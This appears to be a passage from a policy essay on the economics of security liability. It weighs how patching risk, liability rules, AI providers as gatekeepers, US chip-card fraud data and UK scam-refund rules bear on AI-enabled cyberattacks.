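Hurried fixes can be wrong. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of PHP's October repairs was incomplete and that the project had to patch the problem again on November 19, along with other critical flaws. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another serious flaw became public two days after the October release and was still unpatched on the morning of November 19, nearly four weeks later. Operators who had stayed up to install the October update had to install another.

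Installing updates quickly can also cause the kind of disruption that people fear from an attack. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its protective software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and banks and broadcasters also had trouble. The update was meant to help the software recognise new methods of attack, not to repair a flaw. CrowdStrike hadn't tried it on a small group of customers first.

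Operators test updates before installing them because small risks add up. Suppose one update in 100 breaks something important. A technician who installs 50 updates a year without testing has about a 40% chance of at least one breakdown. If AI-assisted discovery raises the number of updates to 200, the chance is about 87%. Testing every update would prevent most of these breakdowns, but testing 200 updates would take four times as much work as testing 50, and each flaw would stay open longer while its update was tested.

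Operators can reduce the conflict by updating a few machines first, updating the rest once those have run normally for some hours, and preparing a quick way to undo a bad update. These steps are much easier for a company with thousands of similar computers than for a hospital with one server for each job. The hospital also has to weigh the harm a faulty update could do against the risk of staying exposed. An hour without the appointments page does little harm, so the technician should probably install that fix at once. For a machine that doses patients, a faulty update could be worse than a few more days of exposure, especially if the machine isn't connected to the internet.

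### Small organisations, volunteers and old equipment

Organisations with less money often get protection later. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, protected its paying customers against the July flaw on the day of the fix. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) states that users of the free version had to wait 30 days for the same protection, although attackers had begun probing sites within hours. Site owners could avoid the wait by installing WordPress's own fix, but those who hadn't installed it needed the firewall most.

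Being small isn't always a disadvantage. A bakery whose website ran on DreamHost was safe from the PHP flaws without doing anything, because DreamHost had updated its servers. The hospital runs its own server and depends on its one technician. Moving the appointments page to a competent hosting company might protect the hospital better than any training course, though it would then be exposed if someone broke into that company.

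Volunteer-run projects can't hand the work to somebody else. Whittaker says that reports of flaws in PHP are increasing while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share for software they depend on. When the October release moved forward, a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the packages that many operators needed to install it (EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026)). How quickly much of the internet could be repaired that day depended on whether he was free. More money could at least pay for others to fill in when such volunteers are unavailable, whoever ends up liable for the cost.

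Some equipment will never get a fix. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside 12-year-old home routers, storage devices and many office appliances with web-based settings. Servers with PHP 8.1 or older got no official update in October either, so their operators had to find a supplier willing to adapt the fix or move to a newer version that might break their website. Epoch AI's researchers were most worried about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. Xiao and colleagues add industrial controls and medical devices, which operators may be able to shut down only on fixed dates or change only with the manufacturer's permission.

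Faster patching doesn't help devices that have no patches available. Software makers could prevent many flaws by using programming languages that rule out common memory errors, as Xiao and colleagues suggest, but this would protect new products long before old ones. In the meantime, operators have to control who can reach the equipment. Sanabria considers most of the old PHP devices low-risk as long as they aren't exposed to an untrusted network. The hospital's technician can't rewrite the software in a ten-year-old scanner, but can put it on a network with no route to the internet, which also protects it against flaws nobody has found yet.

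## Which party should pay: the economics of liability

Hardening is sometimes slow because the people who could do it wouldn't bear the loss if they didn't. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, expects security problems wherever one party can protect a system and another suffers when it fails. In an example he borrows from the economist Hal Varian, a computer owner might happily spend $100 on antivirus software but wouldn't spend even $1 to stop criminals using the machine to attack Amazon. An AI provider is in much the same position when a customer uses its model to attack a hospital. Shifting liability moves the loss to another party, in the hope that whoever pays will do more to prevent it.

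### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi was the first to study closely how liability rules change people's behaviour. Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) and other early work refer to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a loss at the lowest cost. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives a simple example in which one party can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the other by spending 20. Only the first party should act, because it would be wasteful for both to do so, and it will act if it has to pay for the loss.

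Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that making one party pay for all the harm works only if either party can prevent it alone. He thinks both sides should take some care in most real accidents. The same is usually true of AI-enabled attacks, since a provider's filters miss some attackers and a hospital that installs every fix can still be breached through a flaw nobody has reported.

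### When both parties can take care

According to Shavell, Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, gave the first formal proofs of how liability rules affect two parties who can both reduce a risk. In the model, the best outcome is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

x + y + p(x, y)L

Here x is the provider's spending on care, y is the target's, p(x, y) is the chance of harm given both amounts, and L is the loss. The sum includes everyone's costs, regardless of who pays them.

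In a hypothetical example, a successful attack costs the target 100. If nobody takes precautions, the chance of harm is 0.5, so the expected loss is 50. Hardening costs the target 10 and stops 60% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Restricting the model costs the provider 10 and stops 30%.

| Who takes care | Chance of harm | Total cost if the restriction protects one target | Total cost per target if it protects ten |
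| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Target only | 0.2 | 30 | 30 |
| Provider only | 0.35 | 45 | 36 |
| Both | 0.14 | 34 | 25 |

If the restriction protects only one target, the target should act alone, because restricting the model as well would cost 10 and reduce the expected loss by only 6, from 20 to 14. But a filter on a model protects every organisation that the model's users might attack. If it protects ten targets, it costs 1 per target, which is less than the saving of 6, so both parties should act.

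Now suppose that a share s of attackers, instead of staying with the restricted model, switch to an unrestricted one that works just as well. Adding restriction to hardening then saves 6(1 − s) and still costs 1, so it costs more than it saves once s passes 5/6, or about 83%. The existence of good open-weight models therefore doesn't by itself make a restriction pointless, since its value depends on how many attackers use them. That share probably rises in the months after a capability first appears, so a restriction that is worthwhile during the adaptation buffer may not be worthwhile afterwards.

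A restriction is worth more when targets are less hardened. For a hospital that hasn't hardened anything, a restriction saves 15(1 − s), which covers its cost until s reaches about 93%.

The cost of a restriction should also include the work that honest customers lose because of it. If the filter's mistaken refusals cost them 2 per target, the full cost rises from 1 to 3, and the restriction is no longer worthwhile once half the attackers have switched. The real figures are hard to find, even for Fable 5's filters.

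### What the parties do under different rules

The sum shows what the two parties ought to do, but their actual behavior depends on who pays. Under strict liability, a party pays for all the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than "due care", a standard set by the courts. The next table uses the ten-target version of the example and assumes that no attackers switch.

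| Rule | Does the provider restrict? | Does the target harden? | Total cost per target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target bears every loss | No | Yes | 30 |
| Provider pays for every loss | Yes | No | 36 |
| Provider pays, unless the target failed to harden | Yes | Yes | 25 |
| Provider pays only if it failed to restrict | Yes | Yes | 25 |

Suppose spending 10 on hardening reduces a target's expected loss from 50 to 20. A target that bears its own losses will harden. If the provider has to pay for all losses, it restricts its model, but the target has no reason to spend on hardening because it is reimbursed after every attack. The result is worse than if the provider had no liability.

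The table shows an extreme case of moral hazard, and real targets would be less careless than it suggests. Shavell notes that victims still have a reason to be careful when compensation can't make up for the whole harm. A hospital, for example, would want to avoid cancelling two weeks of operations even if it were later compensated.

The last two rules get both parties to act. If the provider pays only when the target has hardened, the target hardens to avoid bearing the loss. The provider then spends 1 to reduce its expected payments from 20 to 14. Under the negligence rule, the provider spends 1 to avoid liability. The target knows it will bear any remaining loss, so it spends 10 to reduce that loss from 35 to 14. Brown proved that this result holds generally, provided that courts set due care at the right level.

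Setting the level of care that a negligence rule requires is difficult. Shavell explains that to decide how much care one party should have taken, a court usually has to know what the other could have done and at what cost. A negligence rule also does little to encourage care that courts can't observe. A court can check whether a provider had a filter, but it can't as easily check how attentively the provider's staff read the accounts the filter flagged.

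Negligence and strict liability also affect a company's decision to release a model differently. A provider that has taken due care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so a negligence rule gives it too little reason to hold back a model that is dangerous even with good safeguards. Under strict liability, it would pay for that harm and would release the model only if the benefits exceeded the harm. But this argument assumes that the company receives the benefits. A developer that gives away an open-weight model receives few of them, so strict liability could stop it from releasing a model that would do more good than harm.

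Dividing each loss among several parties weakens each party's incentive to prevent it. In the example, if the provider and the target each bear half, hardening saves the target 10.5 and costs it 10, so it is barely worthwhile. If a phone company joins them and each bears a third, hardening saves the target only 7 and is no longer worth its cost. A negligence rule that applies to all of them avoids this problem, because a party that is careless while the others are careful bears the whole loss.

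### Weakest party, strongest party or total effort

With more than two parties, it matters how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, using a city's walls as the example. The city may have a single wall whose strength depends on the builders' total effort, a wall of uneven height that is only as good as its lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters.

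The number of flaws found in software depends mostly on the total effort spent searching, since each tester may find something the others missed. Varian shows that in this case the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Total effort is always too low, and the party doing the work may not be the one that could do it most cheaply. His remedy is to make the party that could do it most cheaply liable for everyone's losses, so Calabresi's least-cost avoider is the right party to hold liable here.

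Repairing a software flaw is closer to a problem in which the best single effort determines everyone's safety, because one good fix from the software maker can protect all users. Installing the fix is a weakest-link problem in any network where an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Everyone's safety on such a network depends on the party with the least to gain from installing the fix relative to its costs.

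Restricting AI models is also largely a weakest-link problem, because an attacker refused by four providers needs only a fifth that will help. Varian finds that adding parties makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. A growing number of capable AI companies should therefore help defenders find flaws but make restrictions easier to evade. He also shows that strict liability generally fails in weakest-link cases and that courts need a due-care standard instead. For AI, that standard would have to cover every provider an attacker could use, including foreign ones, which would be difficult for one country's courts to achieve.

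Moore and Anderson's *Economics and Internet Security* (2011) describes a variation in which only the least protected parties suffer. Spammers, for instance, don't care whose computers they take over as long as they get enough of them, so they pick the easy ones. A bank in this position can protect itself by being slightly harder to rob than its rivals, so making it pay for fraud may shift a good deal of that fraud to them.

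Moore and Anderson also discuss a model in which a defender who doesn't know where attackers will strike can sensibly wait, see what they hit and repair that. This is reasonable advice for a bank facing thousands of small frauds, but terrible for a laboratory worried about an engineered virus, because the first successful attack could be the disaster.

Varian's paper ends with a short model of an attacker and a defender. Each compares the cost of a unit of effort with the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side 1, and winning is worth 100 to the defender and 50 to the attacker. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.02, so the attacker gives up. If AI reduces the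 attacker's cost to 0.4, the attacker's ratio drops to 0.008, below the defender's, and the attacks begin. If AI reduces both sides' costs equally, the attacker still gives up. The model is very simple, but it explains why people who agree about AI's abilities can disagree about the danger. They may disagree about whose costs will fall further.

### Would AI providers make good gatekeepers?

Courts usually make people pay for their own wrongdoing. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when courts should also penalise someone who could have stopped a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. In an early proposal for the internet, Varian wanted network operators to bear the costs of attacks that flood a website with traffic from their networks. The operators could then press their users to install protective software,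 or supply it themselves.

Kraakman set four conditions for this kind of liability, and Zittrain (2006) quotes them and applies them to online services in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*. The first is that there must be serious misconduct that no practical penalty can deter. AI-enabled attacks often meet this condition. The scammer who cloned the grandson's voice may live in a country whose police won't help, and no court will deter hackers who work for a foreign state.

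Next, the gatekeeper must have too little incentive to act on its own. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when no law required it to, and a company whose model helped to shut down a hospital would get bad publicity. But the company wouldn't pay for the hospital's losses, and a provider that refuses more requests than its rivals may lose customers to them. The careless providers that attackers would choose are also the least likely to restrict their models voluntarily.

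Kraakman's third condition is the hardest for AI providers to meet. The gatekeeper must be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has. An accountant can do this if a company can't sell shares without an audit. An AI provider can do it only while its model has an ability that attackers can't get elsewhere. Attackers can already get voice cloning elsewhere. The most advanced hacking abilities may stay out of their reach for some months, though GLM-5.3's success against Firefox shows how much they can already do with a published model. Companies that rent out computers to run such models could also act as gatekeepers, but they couldn't stop someone who owns the hardware.

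Finally, the gatekeeper must be able to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, which depends on the kind of work the customer is doing. Kraakman distinguished between bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch over what they do. A provider can be a bouncer for the general public by closing the accounts of known criminals. It can be something like a chaperone for members of a selective-access programme, whose identity it has checked and whose data it keeps, but not for an anonymous customer who asks for one script about a car crash. Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent third parties, which for AI includes every security researcher whose request is refused.

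Judged by these conditions, the case for gatekeeper liability is strongest for providers of restricted models with rare abilities and weak for providers of the tools used in ordinary fraud.

Two of Zittrain's cases suggest that such liability could discourage companies from monitoring their users. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher of its users' posts because it screened them. CompuServe had earlier avoided liability because a court believed it did not screen posts. The Prodigy court accepted that the company might respond by screening less, and Congress overrode the decision a year later. An AI provider would have the same incentive to monitor its customers less if monitoring increased its liability for what they did.

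The other case is Grokster, whose software let people share music files. It lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but Zittrain observes that the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, since newer versions didn't need a central company. He expected regulators to ask software developers to write programs they could later alter or recall. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, so liability comes too late unless it influences the decision to publish.

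### When the liable party can't pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. In the ten-target example, restricting the model reduces the chance of harm by 0.06 when the target has hardened. This saves 6 in expected damages for a provider that could pay the full 100. If the provider could pay only 15 towards each loss, restricting would save it 0.9 and cost 1, so it wouldn't restrict. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Small companies and volunteers who publish open-weight models are likely to be in this position, but even a large provider could run out of money if one model contributed to attacks on thousands of hospitals.

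One remedy Shavell considers is for the state to require a minimum level of assets, but this keeps out some small companies that would do more good than harm. Another is to require insurance, which works well if insurers can see how careful each customer is and price accordingly. If they can't, insured companies have less reason to be careful. Insurers may also not want the business, because many firms use the same software and one flaw can produce a large number of claims at once, as Anderson and Moore explain in *Information Security Economics*.

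A tax on expected harm partly solves the problem that a company may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. In Shavell's example, a company with $100,000 creates a 1% risk of $1 million in damage. It could not pay for the damage, but it can pay a $10,000 tax on the risk. For an AI model, somebody would have to estimate the risk before release, and people disagree about how large it is. The state can also regulate safeguards directly, though it may know less about them than the companies do.

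### When nobody can see who caused the harm

Liability is meant to make companies prevent harms they can foresee, but an AI provider that can't tell a scam script from a radio play can foresee little. Making it pay for every scam would encourage it to refuse both kinds of script or leave the market, but wouldn't make them easier to tell apart.

Courts also have trouble identifying who caused a harm. A pensioner may not know which company's tool cloned her grandson's voice, and a hospital may never learn whether its attacker used AI. Shavell describes the traditional rule that a defendant pays only if it was more likely than not the cause. If five providers each have a fifth of the market and there is no other evidence of which one was responsible, none of them pays. Courts could instead make each provider pay in proportion to the probability that it was responsible, using market share as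 a rough guide. This would give all five some reason to prevent harm, but a provider with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

Courts can also increase damages to make up for the cases in which a provider escapes liability. If a provider pays in only one case out of four, charging it four times the loss restores the right incentive on average. But this worsens the judgment-proof problem, because the provider owes four times as much when it loses.

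In many cases, victims don't sue because it costs too much. The pensioner won't sue an AI company to get back £8,000 if she would have to spend £15,000 on legal fees that she couldn't recover. Thousands of victims could be in the same position, and the company would pay nothing to any of them.

### When the liable party can pass the cost on

Liability can encourage companies to take care even if they raise their prices to cover it. Under the rule that makes the provider pay when the target has hardened, a provider that restricts its model has costs of 15 per target (1 for the restriction and 14 in expected payments), while one that doesn't has costs of 20. The provider that restricts its model can therefore charge less, which gives it a competitive advantage. Shavell adds that including the expected harm in the price discourages people from buying too much of a dangerous product.

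Liability fails if the company can pass the loss itself to someone else. A provider might require every developer who builds an app on its model to cover any damages. The provider would then have little reason to improve its filters, and the developer, who can't change the model, might be too poor to pay. Anderson and Moore cite research on banks that used the move to online banking to make customers bear risks that the banks had borne with cheques. Anderson calls this "liability dumping", and his comparison of cash-machine fraud in different countries suggests that banks become careless when they can do it.

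## What card fraud shows about shifting liability

Banks, shops and customers have argued over who should pay for card fraud since the first cash machines. The rules have varied between countries and over time, so researchers can compare the theory of liability with what happened.

### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

In an American court case, Dorothy Judd denied making several cash-machine withdrawals, and Citibank insisted she must have made them. As Anderson recounts in *Liability and Computer Security*, the judge ruled that Citibank couldn't simply claim its systems were infallible, because this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on the customer. The US Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was trying to cheat them.

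When customers complained, British banks told them they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes the case of a woman in Hastings. A clerk at her bank issued an extra card for her account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. When she complained, the bank didn't believe her and harassed her. The theft came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed. In another case, a teenage girl pleaded guilty on her lawyer's advice to stealing £40 from her father, when the bank had actually made a clerical error.

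Refusing to believe customers also made fraud harder to detect. English banks argued that a computer fault would produce false withdrawals all over the country, so a disputed withdrawal near the customer's home had to be the customer's fault. But thefts by bank staff also tended to happen near the victim's home, so evidence of those thefts made the banks more confident in their systems.

False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers had predicted that the American rule would bring an avalanche of them. In the two-party example, targets stopped protecting themselves once somebody else paid for every loss. The American figure suggests that moral hazard among bank customers may be fairly small in practice, but it covers only false claims, not losses from customers who grew careless with their cards because they expected a refund.

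### Did the banks that had to pay spend more?

Although American banks had to pay for fraud, Anderson reported in 1994 that British banks were investing more in security. Anderson and Moore later wrote that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". In 1993, however, Anderson had written that the refund rule "helped promote" technologies such as cryptology and video.

There is little evidence on spending, and most of it concerns one kind of equipment, the hardware security module. This is essentially a computer in a safe that handles PINs so that the bank's programmers never see them. British banks used these modules, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson relays salesmen's reports that only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought one by late 1990. This evidence doesn't measure either country's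 total bank spending on security, which includes cameras, audits and staff checks.

The fraud figures are weak too. Anderson thought the losses were hard to quantify because British branches sent complainants away and nobody kept central records. In 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two cash-machine transactions a day out of three million. During a lawsuit, the admitted error rate rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000.

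Anderson first explained the British spending as a legal precaution, in that banks wanted to be able to point to their modules when they fought customers' claims. American banks had to pay customers anyway, so a module was worth buying only if it prevented enough theft. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the difference still puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested moral hazard in 2000. According to this explanation, British bank staff became careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, and fraud spread as a result. Anderson and Moore say only that this "may have been" what happened.

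The two explanations are compatible. A bank that can avoid paying by showing that its system is secure has reason to buy equipment that will impress a court, but less reason to check whether a clerk is issuing extra cards. One bank abolished several controls that required two people to handle new cards and PINs together, and its losses increased tenfold. Keeping those controls would have required no new technology. Security spending is therefore a poor measure of whether liability works. An AI provider that could escape liability by pointing to its filters might also spend money on safety measures that look convincing instead of ones that prevent harm.

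### The chip-card deadline of October 2015

The American move to chip cards provides much better data. The magnetic stripe on an older card transmits the same information for every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied code is almost useless. The technology is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

Many other countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s, often because governments pushed for them. In the United States, the card networks instead encouraged adoption by changing who paid for fraud. Before October 1, 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for fraud in shops. From that date, the shop had to pay for counterfeit fraud if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop had no terminal that could read it. If both or neither had adopted chips, the bank still paid. This resembles a negligence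 rule in which having a chip terminal is the required level of care.

Chip payments spread quickly. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reported in February 2025 that payments in which a chip terminal read a chip card rose from under 5% of in-person card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, excluding prepaid cards, which reached only 60%. The liability rule probably wasn't the only cause. Digital Transactions' *EMV at 10* notes that the pandemic gave chip terminals a big boost, as customers wanted to pay without touching anything.

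Differences between businesses in the first year suggest that the threat of fraud losses did influence how quickly they switched to chip terminals. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compares how much different businesses lost to fraud on payments that still used the stripe. On $1 million of such payments, a department store would have lost about $2,500, a grocery or drug store $1,300 and a restaurant $300. Chips accounted for 32% of in-person spending at department stores, 46% at grocery and drug stores and 13% at restaurants. Department stores had the most to lose but didn't have the highest chip share. Restaurants, however, had the least to lose and the lowest share, as we would expect if owners were weighing the cost of a terminal against the cost of fraud.

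Some shops had to pay for fraud even though they had done what the card networks wanted, because a new terminal needed certification before it could accept chip payments. *EMV at 10* reports that certification normally took three or four weeks, but took four to six months for some systems as the deadline approached. Small and medium-sized shops had the most trouble. Visa later limited their liability, for example by exempting counterfeit payments under $25. A liability deadline can only speed up work that the liable party is able to do. A hospital waiting for a manufacturer to approve a repair would have the same problem.

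### What happened to fraud

Hayashi measures fraud in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A rate of 9 basis points means that $9 of every $10,000 spent is fraudulent.

The results differ between two kinds of debit network. Dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it. They share their systems with credit cards and traditionally asked for a signature. Single-message networks, such as STAR and NYCE, do both with one message. They grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally ask for a PIN. Each type handles about half of in-person debit spending.

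| Fraud in shops, in basis points | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-message, counterfeit cards | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Dual-message, lost or stolen cards | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Single-message, counterfeit cards | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Single-message, lost or stolen cards | 1.1 | about 1.6 | 2.2 |

The 2023 figures in Hayashi's February 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed are somewhat better for dual-message networks and worse for single-message ones, but the broad picture is the same. After eight years, counterfeit fraud on the Visa and Mastercard side had fallen by only about a ninth. One consultant told Digital Transactions that the chip rule had brought the "rapid near-elimination of counterfeit card fraud", but that is wrong for American debit cards. In Australia and France, the counterfeit fraud rate was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

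Part of the explanation is that chip cards still have a magnetic stripe. A criminal can hide a device in a card reader, copy the stripes of cards that customers insert, and make duplicates with deliberately damaged chips. When a shop's terminal can't read the chip, it may read the stripe instead, which is called a fallback transaction. The bank generally pays for fraud in fallback transactions, so the shop has little financial reason to refuse them. The bank has a reason to refuse them, but it would also turn away honest customers with broken chips. Hayashi thinks such copying may partly explain why counterfeit fraud on dual-message networks fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then rose again.

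The rise in fraud with lost and stolen cards has more to do with PINs. A chip proves that the card is genuine, but not that the person holding it is the owner. Most countries introduced chips and PINs together. American dual-message networks kept requiring signatures instead, then dropped that requirement in 2018, and some single-message networks began allowing small payments without a PIN.

The liability rule did little to correct this. Hayashi and colleagues explain that Visa and the American PIN networks shifted liability only for counterfeit cards. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also shifted it for lost and stolen cards, to whichever party had the less secure arrangement. A shop on Visa's network could therefore fully meet the new standard by buying a chip terminal, and the rule gave it no reason to ask for a PIN.

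Counterfeiting in the United States might have grown a great deal without chip cards, because fraud had been moving there as other countries adopted chips. It is impossible to say how much fraud the rule prevented, because no comparable group of American shops was exempt for the whole period. Counterfeiting on single-message networks fell substantially up to 2021, but those networks had much less of it to begin with, because a counterfeiter usually needed the PIN as well.

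Digital Transactions puts spending on compliance with the liability shift at an estimated $10.5 billion, most of it by merchants. Americans spent roughly $2.4 trillion in person with debit and prepaid cards in 2023, so preventing fraud equal to one basis point (0.01%) of that spending would have saved about $240 million that year. At that rate, the shift would have to prevent more than four basis points of debit fraud every year for ten years to repay its cost, or fewer if it also reduced credit card fraud. Merchants also got terminals that accept contactless payments, which some would have wanted anyway.

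Hayashi's figures are estimates based on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, whose cards account for over two-thirds of ordinary debit spending. Hayashi had to assume that these banks' customers divided their spending between shops and the internet as everyone else did, and that criminals used all lost and stolen cards in person. If criminals used some of them online, part of the apparent rise in fraud in shops reflects the growth of online shopping. The later briefing implies a counterfeit rate of 8.9 basis points for dual-message networks in 2021, rather than 9.1. The Federal Reserve's comparable estimates for credit cards stop in 2016.

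### Who ended up paying

The rule moved losses much more than it reduced them. When a bank decides that a shop is liable for a fraudulent payment, it takes the money back through a "chargeback". Hayashi and colleagues found that shops' chargeback losses from in-person fraud rose from 1.02 basis points in the year ending September 2014 to 6.88 in the first year of the new rule. Total fraud on magnetic-stripe payments didn't rise over roughly the same period, so most of the increase was losses shifted from banks to shops.

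The study covered between 20% and 30% of signature-based payments on Visa and Mastercard, and some of the companies supplying the data differed between the two years. A different mix of shops could therefore explain some of the change, but a sixfold rise is probably too large for that to explain all of it.

Shops that had switched to chips lost only 0.02 basis points on chip payments, compared with 9.24 on stripe payments. The gap mainly reflects who was liable rather than how well chips prevent fraud. Banks pay for nearly all fraud on chip payments, so a shop's losses would be close to zero even if such fraud were common.

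By 2021, shops were losing 7.9 basis points on in-person payments over dual-message networks, and banks were losing 4.3. The banks' losses had fallen since 2015 even though total fraud on these networks had increased. This is worrying because banks and card networks decide whether a card needs a PIN, and the liability rule had reduced what banks stood to gain from requiring one. Shops couldn't redesign the cards themselves, although they could buy terminals.

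Cardholders' losses also rose, to 2.5 basis points in 2021 and by another 0.8 over the next two years. Neither the law nor the networks' rules on cardholders' liability changed between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds, or customers slower to report problems, but doesn't know which. American law limits a customer's loss to $50 if they report a missing card within two business days of learning it is gone. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a customer who ignores a fraudulent payment on a statement for more than 60 days may have no protection against later ones.

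The Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* report, published in December 2025, shows how losses were divided for all debit and prepaid cards from large banks, including online payments.

| Share of fraud losses | 2011 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks that issue cards | 59.8% | 28.3% |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| Cardholders | under 1.8% | 21.8% |

The chip rule explains only part of the merchants' increase, because much of it comes from the growth of online shopping, where merchants were already liable for most fraud. The cardholders' increase is harder to justify on economic grounds. Cardholders bore 30.7% of the losses from counterfeit cards in 2023, although they can do almost nothing to stop criminals from copying a card's stripe inside a shop's reader. Total fraud grew over the same period, from 7.8 to 17.6 basis points.

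### Where the fraud moved

When chips made cards harder to counterfeit in other countries, criminals turned to online payments, which need only the card's details, and online fraud surged in several of those countries in the 2000s. The Federal Reserve Board describes a similar shift in the United States, but *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found a more gradual change. On dual-message networks, the online fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before the chip rule could have had much effect. It then rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years.

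In an earlier Federal Reserve estimate, which Hayashi and colleagues cite, the fraud rate for remote debit payments rose from 14.7 to 17.8 basis points between 2015 and 2016, so there may have been some displacement in the first year. The amount of online fraud grew much faster than the rate, because online spending on dual-message debit networks increased fivefold between 2011 and 2021, to $1.8 trillion. By 2023, online payments accounted for 54.3% of all debit fraud losses.

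Hayashi offers two reasons why there was no surge. American criminals had less need to move online, since they could still use copied stripes and stolen cards in shops. American companies also had better defences for online payments by 2015 than companies in other countries had when chips were introduced there. The first reason implies that a lack of displacement can be a sign of weak protection. If American shops had been better protected, more fraud might have moved online.

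Australia and France later reduced their online fraud rates with stronger identity checks, substitute card numbers and software that looks for suspicious payments. One of the identity checks, 3D Secure, comes with its own liability shift. If a shop uses it to ask an online customer for a one-time password or fingerprint and the payment still proves fraudulent, the bank pays instead of the shop. Merchants in Australia, Britain and the European Union use 3D Secure widely, but it is less common in the United States, so relief from liability evidently wasn't enough by itself to persuade most American shops.

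Petrol stations provide clearer evidence of displacement. Card networks had given them until October 2020 to adopt chips, five years longer than other businesses, and chips accounted for only 1% of their in-person card sales in the rule's first year. Their fraud losses rose from 1.31 to 5.29 basis points. Since the new rule didn't yet apply to them, Hayashi and colleagues infer that fraud itself had increased. Criminals may have moved there from better-protected shops, or hurried to use cards with copied magnetic stripes while they still worked. Either would be a problem for any plan that protects some targets years before others.

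Tyler Moore, Anderson's co-author, thinks criminals have also moved towards frauds for which no bank has to pay. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, he compares losses reported to the FBI in 2023. People reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually aren't, such as investment scams and fake invoices. Moore concludes that intermediaries control fraud well when they have to pay for it.

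The gap is much weaker evidence than it looks. Victims who get a refund have little reason to tell the FBI, and its figure for card and cheque fraud was only $174 million. Americans spent $4.7 trillion with debit and prepaid cards that year. Even if the large banks in the Federal Reserve Board's survey handled only half of it, a fraud rate of 17.6 basis points implies more than $4 billion in losses. The two groups of crimes also differ in ways unrelated to liability. For example, a bank can recognise a stolen card number more easily than a bad investment that its customer is eager to make.

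Moore's own experience is better evidence of how a company behaves when it doesn't have to pay. In April 2024, he approved a PayPal request for $789.99 because he thought his wife had bought something. When he reported the scam the next evening, PayPal closed the case in 18 minutes, on the grounds that nobody had used his account without permission. It suggested that he contact the seller, who was the scammer. His bank payment didn't clear until more than a day later, but PayPal didn't tell him to try to stop it. Neither PayPal nor his bank refunded him, whereas British banks now have to refund many people who were tricked into sending money themselves.

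## What happened when UK banks had to refund scam victims

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people who fall for an APP scam. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities that send money through Faster Payments, a system that moves money between British accounts almost instantly. The victim's bank pays the refund, up to £85,000 per claim and normally within five business days. It then collects half from the firm that received the money.

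If the pensioner who lost £8,000 to a cloned voice reports the scam, her bank has two hours to alert the mule's bank. Her bank may deduct an "excess" of up to £100, so she gets at least £7,900, and the two banks split the cost. Neither can avoid paying by showing that it was careful.

A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can't refuse on those grounds or deduct the excess if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam much harder to resist. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most payments between a victim's own accounts, or disputes with genuine traders over poor goods.

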